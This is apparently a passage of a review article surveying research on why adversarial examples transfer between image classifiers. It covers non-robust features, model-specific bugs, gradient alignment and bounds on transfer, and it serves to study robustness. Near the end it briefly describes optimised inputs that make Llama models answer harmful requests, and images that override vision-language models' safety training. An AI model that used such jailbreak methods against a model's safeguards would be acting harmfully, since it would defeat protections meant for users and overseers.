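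The first term shrinks as the number of images grows, because the labels are unrelated to the images. With 50,000 images and pixel values that vary by about 0.25, roughly 0.001 remains per pixel. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by about 0.009, so the new weights mostly have the same signs as the old ones. Under the fixed rule, the first term does not shrink and points towards the wrong class, so the perturbations have to outweigh it.

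The arithmetic also raises the objection that the new model only copies the old one. Eric Wallace made a version of this objection in a discussion published by the online journal *Distill*, with experiments in which models learned from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new model does take over features from the old one, and that this was their hypothesis. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the old model that have nothing to do with ordinary images, the new model would have learned those quirks and failed the test. In the formula, $w'$ is useful only if $w$ points in a useful direction.

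Another difficulty, raised by Goh (2019) in *Robust Feature Leakage*, is that small perturbations can also carry faint traces of robust features. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on them alone. With the random labels, this model reached 23.5 per cent on the ordinary test images, which he described as a weak lower bound, so part of the 63.3 per cent probably comes from robust features. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81 per cent, which is below chance. The fixed-rule result of 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence than the random-label result, even though it is lower.

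To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images altered with the ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. They also measured how often attacks made on the ResNet-50 fooled standard models of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the altered images were also fooled more often, and the same relation held for targeted attacks. Shared features would produce this result, since an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features from altered images should also learn them from ordinary ones. But the correlation covers only five architectures and one source model, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both the learning and the transfer.

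### Adversarial examples that fool only one model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples that contain almost nothing a second model would respond to. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss of the attacked model $f$ on the wrong class $t$. Nakkiran's attack also keeps the ten other models $f_i$ correct, by minimising

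$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

He then tested the adversarial examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the attack had not used, and counted a transfer only if the model predicted the chosen wrong class. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

| Attack | Fools its source | Transfers to a new model | Relabelled training: accuracy on correct labels | Relabelled training: accuracy on shifted labels |
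|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fools its source model about as often as PGD does, but almost never fools a new model. A model trained on the resulting images learns to associate their visible content with the shifted labels, and learns almost nothing useful from the perturbations. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features, but that "bugs", errors peculiar to one classifier, are also abundant.

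Nakkiran also built a problem that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the training labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can solve the problem perfectly even if an attacker may change every pixel by 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, and became vulnerable later by fitting the errors in the labels.

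Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a model's bugs would not remove the problem. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supported their view, because a new model learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer. When they added his data to their plot of learning against transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend line. This strengthens the connection between learning and transfer, since Nakkiran deliberately changed the perturbations and kept the architecture the same, whereas the original comparison was only between architectures.

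Engstrom and colleagues also replied that models trained under the fixed rule follow the non-robust features more than the visible content, but this part of their reply is weaker. The claim holds for their own experiment (43.7 per cent against 16.2) and for Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ version (33.2 against 27.3), but his $\ell_\infty$ version gave the opposite result (23.7 against 40.4). Which signal a new model follows more closely appears to depend on the attack and the model.

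Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real images. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows similar cases, such as the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. They argue that their relabelling experiment excludes such cases, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and a model trained on the resulting images would fail on ordinary ones.

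### How many attacks use shared features

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often an ordinary attack produces each. They trained four more copies of the attacked model with the same method, starting from different random weights, and averaged the copies' outputs separately for the original and altered images. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To get a score, they divided this by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' outputs about as much as swapping the picture for one of the other class. A score near 0 means the outputs hardly changed, and the researchers call such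 an example an adversarial bug.

The table gives the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. All the models are ResNet-50s, and the attack is PGD with 100 steps.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
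| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At 1/255, most of the successful attacks on the standard model are close to being bugs, but at 8/255 almost none are. Exploiting a bug apparently takes a smaller change than reversing a feature, and PGD mostly moves towards features once the budget allows. This may partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest successful perturbation produced examples that transferred so poorly. It also means that Ilyas and colleagues' account covers nearly all PGD attacks on standard CIFAR-10 models at the usual 8/255, at least between models trained in the same way.

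The score measures transfer to such models, so it alone cannot show that transferable examples contain useful features. Crawford and colleagues therefore made two further checks. First, they repeated the relabelling experiment. PGD examples gave 62.0 per cent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 per cent with the fixed rule, while those made with Nakkiran's method gave 11.3 and 7.8 per cent. Second, they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds of example. After these changes, the attacked model gave the attacker's chosen label to 95.1 per cent of the PGD examples. It gave that label to only 3.9 per cent of the Nakkiran examples, and the correct label to 85.7 per cent of them. Bugs therefore depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, while the patterns that transfer survive the same changes as real objects do. Crawford and colleagues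 think the two kinds lie on a continuous scale. Their tests cover only convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The middle column of the table shows why the difference matters when testing a training method. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low. It raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent, and earlier work had suggested that it makes models learn more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues followed the gradients of the copies and looked for the smallest perturbation that also fooled the model itself. They found that SAM had removed bugs but left the features as fragile as before. The perturbation averaged 0.013 per pixel (about 3/255) for both standard training and SAM, compared with 0.051 (13/255) for adversarial training.

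*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead traces adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully separate. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, a later layer that reads the first gets −0.5 instead of 0. Such errors do little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker could slightly activate many unrelated features so that the errors add up.

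If that is how an attack works, transfer should depend on whether the two models pack their features in a similar way. They might, because the data determine which features occur together, and attacks would then transfer. If the packing depended mostly on the random starting weights, the attacks would not transfer, like Nakkiran's bugs. Interference that depended on the starting weights cannot explain the relabelling results, because learning the errors caused by another model's packing would not help a new model classify ordinary photographs.

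### Real features or shortcuts for classifiers?

All the models discussed so far learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to models that learn without labels. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who built TA-Bench.) They used three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the images alone. SimCLR learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, MAE learns to fill in missing patches, and DDPM learns to remove added noise.

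Their training images came from another method by Ilyas and colleagues, which starts with an unrelated image or noise and adjusts the pixels until the last layer before a trained network's output responds as it would to a chosen photograph. The result is called a "non-robust" set if that network had standard training and a "robust" set if it had adversarial training. Li and colleagues trained models on each set using four types of learning, including ordinary supervised training. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features each model had learned and divided its accuracy by that of the same type of model trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four types was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. The non-robust set worked well for supervised learning but much worse for the other three. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features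 are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and do not capture what the images show.

The result limits Ilyas and colleagues' account but hardly contradicts it. For a model that reached 90 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, a ratio of 0.307 would correspond to about 28 per cent, well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The comparison may also disadvantage the non-robust set, whose images still look mostly like their unrelated starting points. Training with labels rewards a model for using the faint pattern, while training without labels does not specifically reward using that pattern over the more visible content. Transfer depends on whether the source and target models use the same patterns, even if those patterns are shortcuts. Li and colleagues' account implies that attacks should transfer well between supervised classifiers and poorly between models that learn in different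 ways, and they report that transfer across these types of learning is poor.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, challenged the idea that non-robust features are unrelated to what people see. They suggested that many are small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, and called these features "entangled" with robust ones. To test this, they trained a classifier on relabelled images from which it should learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on images constructed from an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were separate, the classifier should do no better than chance.

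With random labels, the classifier scored between 21.4 and 23.4 per cent on four such CIFAR-10 test sets, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Robust features that leaked into the training set, as Goh described, could account for the difference. Labels assigned by a fixed rule control for this leakage, and with them the scores were barely above chance, at 11.1 to 14.3 per cent. The evidence is clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed rule gave 21.8 to 24.4 per cent against a chance level of 11.1. Entanglement therefore has some support, though little of it comes from CIFAR-10. If it is right, perturbations that alter these shared parts of recognisable patterns should transfer especially well. Springer and colleagues predicted on this basis that robust classifiers would be better sources for transferred attacks.

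Li and colleagues also suggested that robust features alone might not be enough to make a model robust, a second objection to which entanglement is relevant. Ilyas and colleagues had found that standard training on the robust set produced a fairly robust classifier, with 48.2 per cent accuracy under attack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5 per cent for standard training on ordinary images and 82.5 per cent for adversarial training. When Li and colleagues used a stronger attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, they found only limited robustness, and almost none with the other ways of learning.

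Crawford and colleagues found the same weakness but explained it differently. A network trained in the standard way on their robust CIFAR-10 set kept 42.2 per cent accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent. Bugs could have caused the gap, but only 9.6 per cent of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again. A new set of images constructed from this network also looked more like the non-robust set than the robust one. If robust patterns contain smaller, fragile ones, standard training on robust images alone can still produce a network that relies on the fragile ones. The features a model learns therefore depend on how it is trained as well as on the images.

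### When two models give different wrong answers

If an attack adds the features of a particular wrong class, two models that both use those features should make the same mistake. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) by dividing the target model's errors into "same mistakes", where it gives the same wrong label as the source model, and "different mistakes", where it gives another wrong label. They counted only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that the source misclassified after it. Their models included ResNets, VGG networks and a DenseNet. On CIFAR-10, they limited each perturbation to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.0.

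Most of the target's errors were same mistakes, and pairs of models with more errors overall also had more same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because same mistakes make up most of the total errors. Same mistakes could also occur because some classes look alike, as with Goodfellow and colleagues' digits, but a test on photographs of 100 types of aircraft helps to exclude this explanation. The attacker chose the wrong type at random, and when attacks made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16, VGG-16 gave the chosen type in 6.0 to 9.8 per cent of cases. Random errors would have matched it about 1 per cent of the time.

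Different mistakes are harder to explain, because they occurred even between nearly identical models. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, one-step targeted attacks caused different mistakes in around 20 per cent of cases between two networks with the same architecture and starting weights. The networks differed only through chance during training, such as the order of the images. A larger budget made same mistakes more common but did not reduce different ones.

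Waseda and colleagues suggested that an altered image can contain non-robust features of two wrong classes, such as dog and frog, and that one model gives more weight to the dog features and the other to the frog features. They tested this by attacking two models together, pushing the first towards one random class and the second towards another. They then made two training sets from the altered images, one labelled with the first model's wrong class and one with the second's, and trained new models on each.

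When the two original models were ResNet-18s that had started from the same weights, new models trained on either set of labels scored between 50.1 and 59.2 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so the same perturbations contained useful features of both classes. When the pair was a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, new models of both architectures again learned from the labels meant for ResNet-18, scoring 51.3 and 53.9 per cent. With the labels meant for VGG-16, a new VGG-16 scored 71.0 per cent, but a new ResNet-18 scored 10.2, which is practically the same as guessing, although Waseda and colleagues count it as above chance. Unless that training run failed, the perturbations contained a pattern that one architecture could learn and the other could not, and an attack that relied on it would probably not transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-18.

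Because the attack was designed to produce different mistakes, the experiment shows only that features can cause them when models use those features differently. It does not measure how often this happens in an ordinary transferred attack, and Waseda and colleagues leave open whether another mechanism contributes.

They also tried to restrict an attack to features that several models use, by computing it on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together and testing it on VGG-16. Out of 5,000 images, same mistakes rose from 426 with ResNet-18 alone to 842 with both models, and different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. But the joint attack also failed to fool ResNet-18 on 1,988 images, up from 414, because it left out features that only ResNet-18 used. Among the images that did fool ResNet-18, different mistakes rose from 5.5 to 7.2 per cent. Same mistakes rose much more, from 9.3 to 28.0 per cent, so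 the joint attack did favour features that VGG-16 shared.

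## When does a perturbation that raises one model's loss raise another's?

Two models that use the same fragile pattern should respond similarly when an attacker alters it. Their input gradients predict how similar the responses will be when the perturbation is small. For larger perturbations, the location of each model's decision boundary (the set of images at which its prediction changes) matters more.

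### A step along the source's gradient

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the pixels, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's loss by about $g_t \cdot \delta$, which multiplies each pixel's change by the matching entry of $g_t$ and adds up the results. FGSM on the source sets $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, so

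$$\Delta L_t \approx \epsilon \; g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s) \leq \epsilon \, \|g_t\|_1$$

where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g_t$. Only a step that matches the sign of every non-zero entry of $g_t$ reaches this limit.

Suppose an image has four pixel values, with $g_s = (3, -1, 2, -2)$ and $g_t = (2, 1, 1, -1)$.

| Pixel | $g_s$ | Step | $g_t$ | Change in the target's loss |
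|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $+\epsilon$ | 2 | $+2\epsilon$ |
| 2 | −1 | $-\epsilon$ | 1 | $-\epsilon$ |
| 3 | 2 | $+\epsilon$ | 1 | $+\epsilon$ |
| 4 | −2 | $-\epsilon$ | −1 | $+\epsilon$ |

The transferred step raises the target's loss by $3\epsilon$ out of a possible $5\epsilon$, or 60 per cent. The shortfall comes only from the second pixel, where the two gradients have opposite signs. In general, if the signs agree at pixels that hold a share $p$ of $\|g_t\|_1$, the step achieves $2p - 1$ of the maximum increase, and here $p$ is 0.8.

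The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is $9/(\sqrt{18}\sqrt{7})$, or about 0.80. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the cosine equals the share of the maximum that a step along $g_s$ achieves. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it only roughly indicates the share, which is 60 per cent here.

Transfer can differ between the two directions even though the cosine is the same. If the two models swap roles, the step raises the new target's loss by $6\epsilon$ out of a possible $8\epsilon$, because the new target has larger gradients and the signs disagree only at its smallest entry. In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) attributed one-way transfer between models of the same architecture to such differences in gradient size.

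A perturbation can raise the target model's loss without changing its prediction. If it lowers the probability of the correct class from 95 to 60 per cent, the cross-entropy rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.51, but the correct class is still the most probable. With ten classes, this can hold even at 11 per cent, a loss of 2.2, if the other nine share the rest evenly.

The linear approximation can also be very inaccurate about the size of the change. An 8/255 attack shifts the score of the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of magnitude 2 by about 193. If the classifier gives an image's correct label 99.99 per cent probability, the loss is almost flat at that image, so the gradient predicts a rise of about 0.02, while the actual rise is about 184. The gradient's direction is right, but its length mostly reflects the model's confidence. Measuring the change in the scores before the softmax avoids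 this problem.

Curvature also makes the linear estimate inaccurate. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance, the estimate is off by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ for a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\epsilon$, so doubling the budget can quadruple the error. The two models' gradients may also agree at the original image but not at the later points of a many-step attack. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) describes a source model trained to imitate other models, which transferred well under one-step attacks but worse under PGD. The paper's explanation is that the imitation had captured the initial gradient direction but not the more distant boundaries. However, PGD goes no further from the image than one-step FGSM under the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, so it may instead have fitted the perturbation too closely to the source model.

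### Gradient size, alignment and variability

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives two measures from the linear approximation. The first is the size of the target's gradient, $\|g_t\|_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits how much any small perturbation can raise the target's loss. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine between $g_s$ and $g_t$. A transferred attack can fail because either is low, but only a small gradient also weakens a white-box attack on the target.

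The third measure is the variability of the source's loss:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[L_s(x,y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[L_s(x,y)\right]^2$$

Here $L_s$ is the source model's loss at the attacked image, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over source models trained on different samples of the same data. If this variance is large, an attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only in the source model, much like the errors that Nakkiran's attack exploited.

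Demontis and colleagues tested the measures on models trained to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the source on a different 5,900, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits. The source models were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of each. The low-complexity version had stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the function smoother.

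At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the low-complexity version of every model type had smaller gradients, resisted white-box attacks better, and produced adversarial examples that transferred better. All these comparisons had p-values below 0.01, which the test used gives only when all ten repetitions agree. The same pattern held for every type in at least nine of ten repetitions on a second task, detecting malicious Android apps. Gradient sizes are comparable only within a type, though, since high-complexity logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable.

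Across model types, pairs of source and target models with higher cosine alignment had more similar white-box and transferred perturbations, and the target's error under a transferred attack was closer to its error under a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Attacks from source models with higher variability transferred less well on average.

Demontis and colleagues also found transfer that the target's gradients could not predict. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, changes its output in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks made on most of the other models still fooled the forests, even with small perturbations. In one tree, a branch depended on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The linear limit does not always hold either. In their tests of attacks that corrupt the training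 data, a transferred attack sometimes did more harm than a white-box one, probably because a smoother source model led it past small local peaks.

These correlations don't show whether alignment itself causes transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a more direct test on MNIST with 16 pairs of LeNets, which are small convolutional networks. Eight pairs were trained to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92 per cent for the parallel pairs and 17 per cent for the perpendicular pairs. The angle between the gradients clearly matters, although the training may also have changed their size or how quickly they vary.

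### How attacks transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

Gradient alignment between ordinary networks can be very low. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared several image classifiers, including ResNets, and found that the cosine between the gradients of any two different models was close to 0. Untargeted attacks still transferred between them.

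Because images have so many pixels, a perturbation can transfer even if it agrees only slightly with the second model's gradient. In the linear classifier above, a step whose signs match the gradient's at 52.5 per cent of the pixels changes the score by only 5 per cent of the maximum. But the maximum is 193, so the score still shifts by almost 10, which is enough to reverse many predictions. Random signs typically shift it by 3 or 4 in either direction. A white-box attack often changes the score far more than it needs to, so a small fraction of that change may be enough to fool another model.

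Liu and colleagues offered another partial explanation. They plotted the labels that each model gave to images on a plane through the original image. Far from the original, the labels differed between models, even among the ResNets. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the correct label, even if the models disagree on the new label, while a targeted attack has to reach a region where they agree on the target label.

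*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which uses targeted attacks, fits this explanation. It compares which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to. When at least one classifier in a pair lacked adversarial training, the similarity was near zero and transfer was weak. Pairs in which both were adversarially trained had consistently positive similarity and stronger transfer, even with ordinary PGD.

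### Upper and lower bounds on transfer

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved limits on how often an attack can transfer. They count a targeted attack as transferred if both models classify the original image correctly and both give the altered one the attacker's chosen class. Both models must be $\beta$-smooth, meaning that the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ times the $\ell_2$ distance between any two inputs. The perturbation has an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$, and for the lower bound the attack must fool the source with a known minimum probability. That bound then has roughly the form

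$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \geq C - k\sqrt{1 - \cos_{\min}}$$

where $\cos_{\min}$ is the lowest cosine between the two gradients for any input and label. The constants $C$ and $k$ depend on the models' error rates, gradient sizes and smoothness, on the budget and on how reliably the attack fools the source. Transfer is therefore guaranteed to some degree if the gradients align everywhere and the other terms are favourable.

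The upper bound also assumes that no gradient of either model is longer than $B$:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \leq \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\cos_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the chosen wrong class before the attack, and $\cos_{\max}$ is the highest cosine. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. Untargeted attacks have bounds of a similar form.

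For example, let both average losses be 0.05, with $\ell_{\min} = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $B = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. If the gradients coincide, the bound is 13.3 per cent. Making them perpendicular everywhere lowers it only to 9.6 per cent, whereas halving $B$ with coinciding gradients lowers it to 5.7 per cent. With coinciding gradients, $B = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, the denominator is zero and there is no bound.

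Perpendicular gradients help so little here because the square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A perturbation halfway between two perpendicular gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The bound has to cover that perturbation, although an attacker who sees only the source's gradient would not know to choose it. Yang and colleagues also point out that if two decision boundaries are jagged enough, they can run arbitrarily close together while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. When they trained groups of CIFAR-10 models for perpendicular gradients alone, white-box PGD on the combined model still reduced its accuracy to zero.

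The bounds are more useful for identifying which properties matter than for calculating a transfer rate. The worst input determines each constant, so one image with aligned gradients can set $\cos_{\max}$ to 1 whatever the average is. Read literally, $\ell_{\min}$ includes images that really belong to the chosen class, whose loss is near zero, so the upper bound is useful only if $\ell_{\min}$ excludes them. A ReLU network's gradient also jumps where two of its linear pieces meet, so no finite $\beta$ holds for all inputs.

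*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates the upper bound with a separate gradient size and smoothness for each model, and estimates smoothness locally. This estimate can be computed for a real network, but it may be lower than the worst case, and then the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

### How much room attacks share

Many directions can fool the target, so an attacker does not have to find the best one. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the loss enough to fool the model.

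Suppose a model is fooled once its loss rises by $\gamma$. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\epsilon$ achieves this if its cosine with the loss gradient $g$ is at least $\alpha = \gamma / (\epsilon \|g\|_2)$. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular perturbations can fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the maximum number is $1/\alpha^2$ rounded down, or the number of pixels if that is smaller. If the best attack raises the loss by five times the amount needed, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are 25 such perturbations.

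They constructed these sets on a source model, then checked which members fooled it and which also fooled a target model. All the networks classified MNIST digits, and each perturbation had an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 5.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular perturbations that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Those that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
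| Random mixtures that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The first two rows are averages per image. Random mixtures of the perturbations in a set also succeed, which means that the directions span a continuous region of adversarial examples. The often-quoted figure of about 25 dimensions comes from one pair of small fully connected networks, and the convolutional pair shared only about two. The perturbation budget was also large. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it changes each by 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, almost six times 8/255. On the fully connected pair, about 19 directions per image fooled the source but not the target, so an attack that fools one model can fail on the other because of its direction.

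Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far apart the boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network lie. They moved from each test image in a straight line until a model's label changed, and recorded the distance. The difference between two models' distances along the same line is the gap between their boundaries. The lines ran towards the nearest test image of another class, towards an adversarial example, or towards a random input that the model put in another class.

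For most pairs, the gap was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary, even along random lines. Along adversarial lines between two neural networks, the average distance was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32. An attack of size 2 would therefore usually cross both boundaries, and the budget allowed attacks of up to size 5. But attacks made on the support vector machine had much larger gaps along adversarial lines. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was due to how the machine combines two-class decisions.

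### Two fragile models that do not fool each other

Tramèr and colleagues found a case that supports the view that perturbations inevitably transfer between models that are both accurate and easy to attack. Without using any source model, they shifted images of 3s towards the average 7, and images of 7s towards the average 3. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear model, from 99.3 to 51 per cent for a quadratic one and from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a neural network. A convolutional network still reached 76 per cent. They also proved that such a shift makes a model misclassify some images if the model's internal features roughly preserve the shift's direction and its final layer relies on the difference between the class averages.

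On the original 3s and 7s, the linear and quadratic models were more than 98 per cent accurate, and gradient attacks transferred between them over 60 per cent of the time. To make transfer fail, Tramèr and colleagues then gave two central pixels values that could be positive or negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

Neither of the two central pixels predicts the label on its own, so the linear model uses neither. The quadratic model can multiply them, and their product predicts the label perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two pixels' signs matched fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack fooled the other model. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

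The two models had the same inputs, labels and high accuracy, and each resisted attacks made against the other, although neither was robust. Because the pixels were artificial, the result does not show how common this is in real photographs.

### Attacks on hidden layers

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks that change pixels, like those described so far, with attacks that change a network's representation of the input, meaning the numbers inside the network. Two networks can compute exactly the same output even if one stores the evidence for "cat" in its first hidden unit and the other in its second. Any change to the image then has the same effect on both outputs, but directly raising the first hidden unit increases the evidence for "cat" only in the first network.

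In the general case, Gupta and colleagues write the first network as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a representation with $H$ numbers and $w$ holds the weights that turn it into an output. The second network has representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two outputs agree for every image and every attack on pixels transfers perfectly. But adding $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. For the strongest $\ell_2$ attack on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first is

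$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, $R$ has mean 0 and variance $1/H$. With 512 hidden units, the second network's output would typically change about 4 per cent as much as the first's, and would be equally likely to move in the same direction or the opposite one.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They looked for a single perturbation, applied to either the pixels or a hidden layer, that made the networks assign all 20 images of one class to another class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to make them. Hidden-layer perturbations lost most of their effect on those networks, though first-layer ones sometimes transferred a little, possibly because early representations differ less between networks.

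The mathematics explains the failure of hidden-layer attacks better than the success of pixel attacks. It assumes that both networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why separately trained networks respond alike when a photograph's pixels change by only a few levels. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Their smallest limit on pixel changes, 0.25, is also about eight times 8/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, so their pixel attacks may have added visible parts of the chosen class.

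Hidden-layer attacks should transfer between models whose representations already match, and further tests support this. The researchers optimised a sequence of vectors, given to a language model in place of words, to make it answer harmful requests. The sequence transferred well between 13 versions of one Llama model, whose representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. It mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, where the average was below 0.05.

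They use the same reasoning to explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer images that override safety training from one vision-language model to another. In the models those studies tested, a separately trained component translates each image for the language model, so altering the image may act more like changing a hidden layer than like changing an ordinary input. The evidence doesn't fully support this explanation, because other studies have transferred altered images between such models when the attack had a narrower goal or changed the image in meaningful ways.

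### What makes the gradients align

One proposed cause of alignment between two models' input gradients is that the models use the same non-robust features. By the chain rule, a model's input gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the features it uses. If two models both use a faint texture to distinguish cats from dogs, both input gradients contain a component in the direction of that texture.

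For instance, let the texture have direction $u$, and let each model also use a pattern of its own, with directions $v_s$ and $v_t$. If the three directions are perpendicular and of unit length, then

$$g_s = a u + b v_s, \qquad g_t = a u + b v_t, \qquad \cos(g_s, g_t) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If $b$ is three times $a$, the cosine is only 0.1, but an attacker can still use the feature the models share to fool both. The near-zero cosines that Liu and colleagues found therefore do not rule out shared features.

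High gradient alignment could have causes other than shared features in the data. Networks that are nearly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, would also have aligned gradients, and a common architecture could make networks favour similar directions whatever they learned. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment gives separate evidence that points to the data, because the new model learned patterns from the perturbations and could use them to classify ordinary photographs. Tramèr and colleagues' shift between class averages also suggests that the cause is in the data, since it fooled several kinds of model without using any model's gradients.

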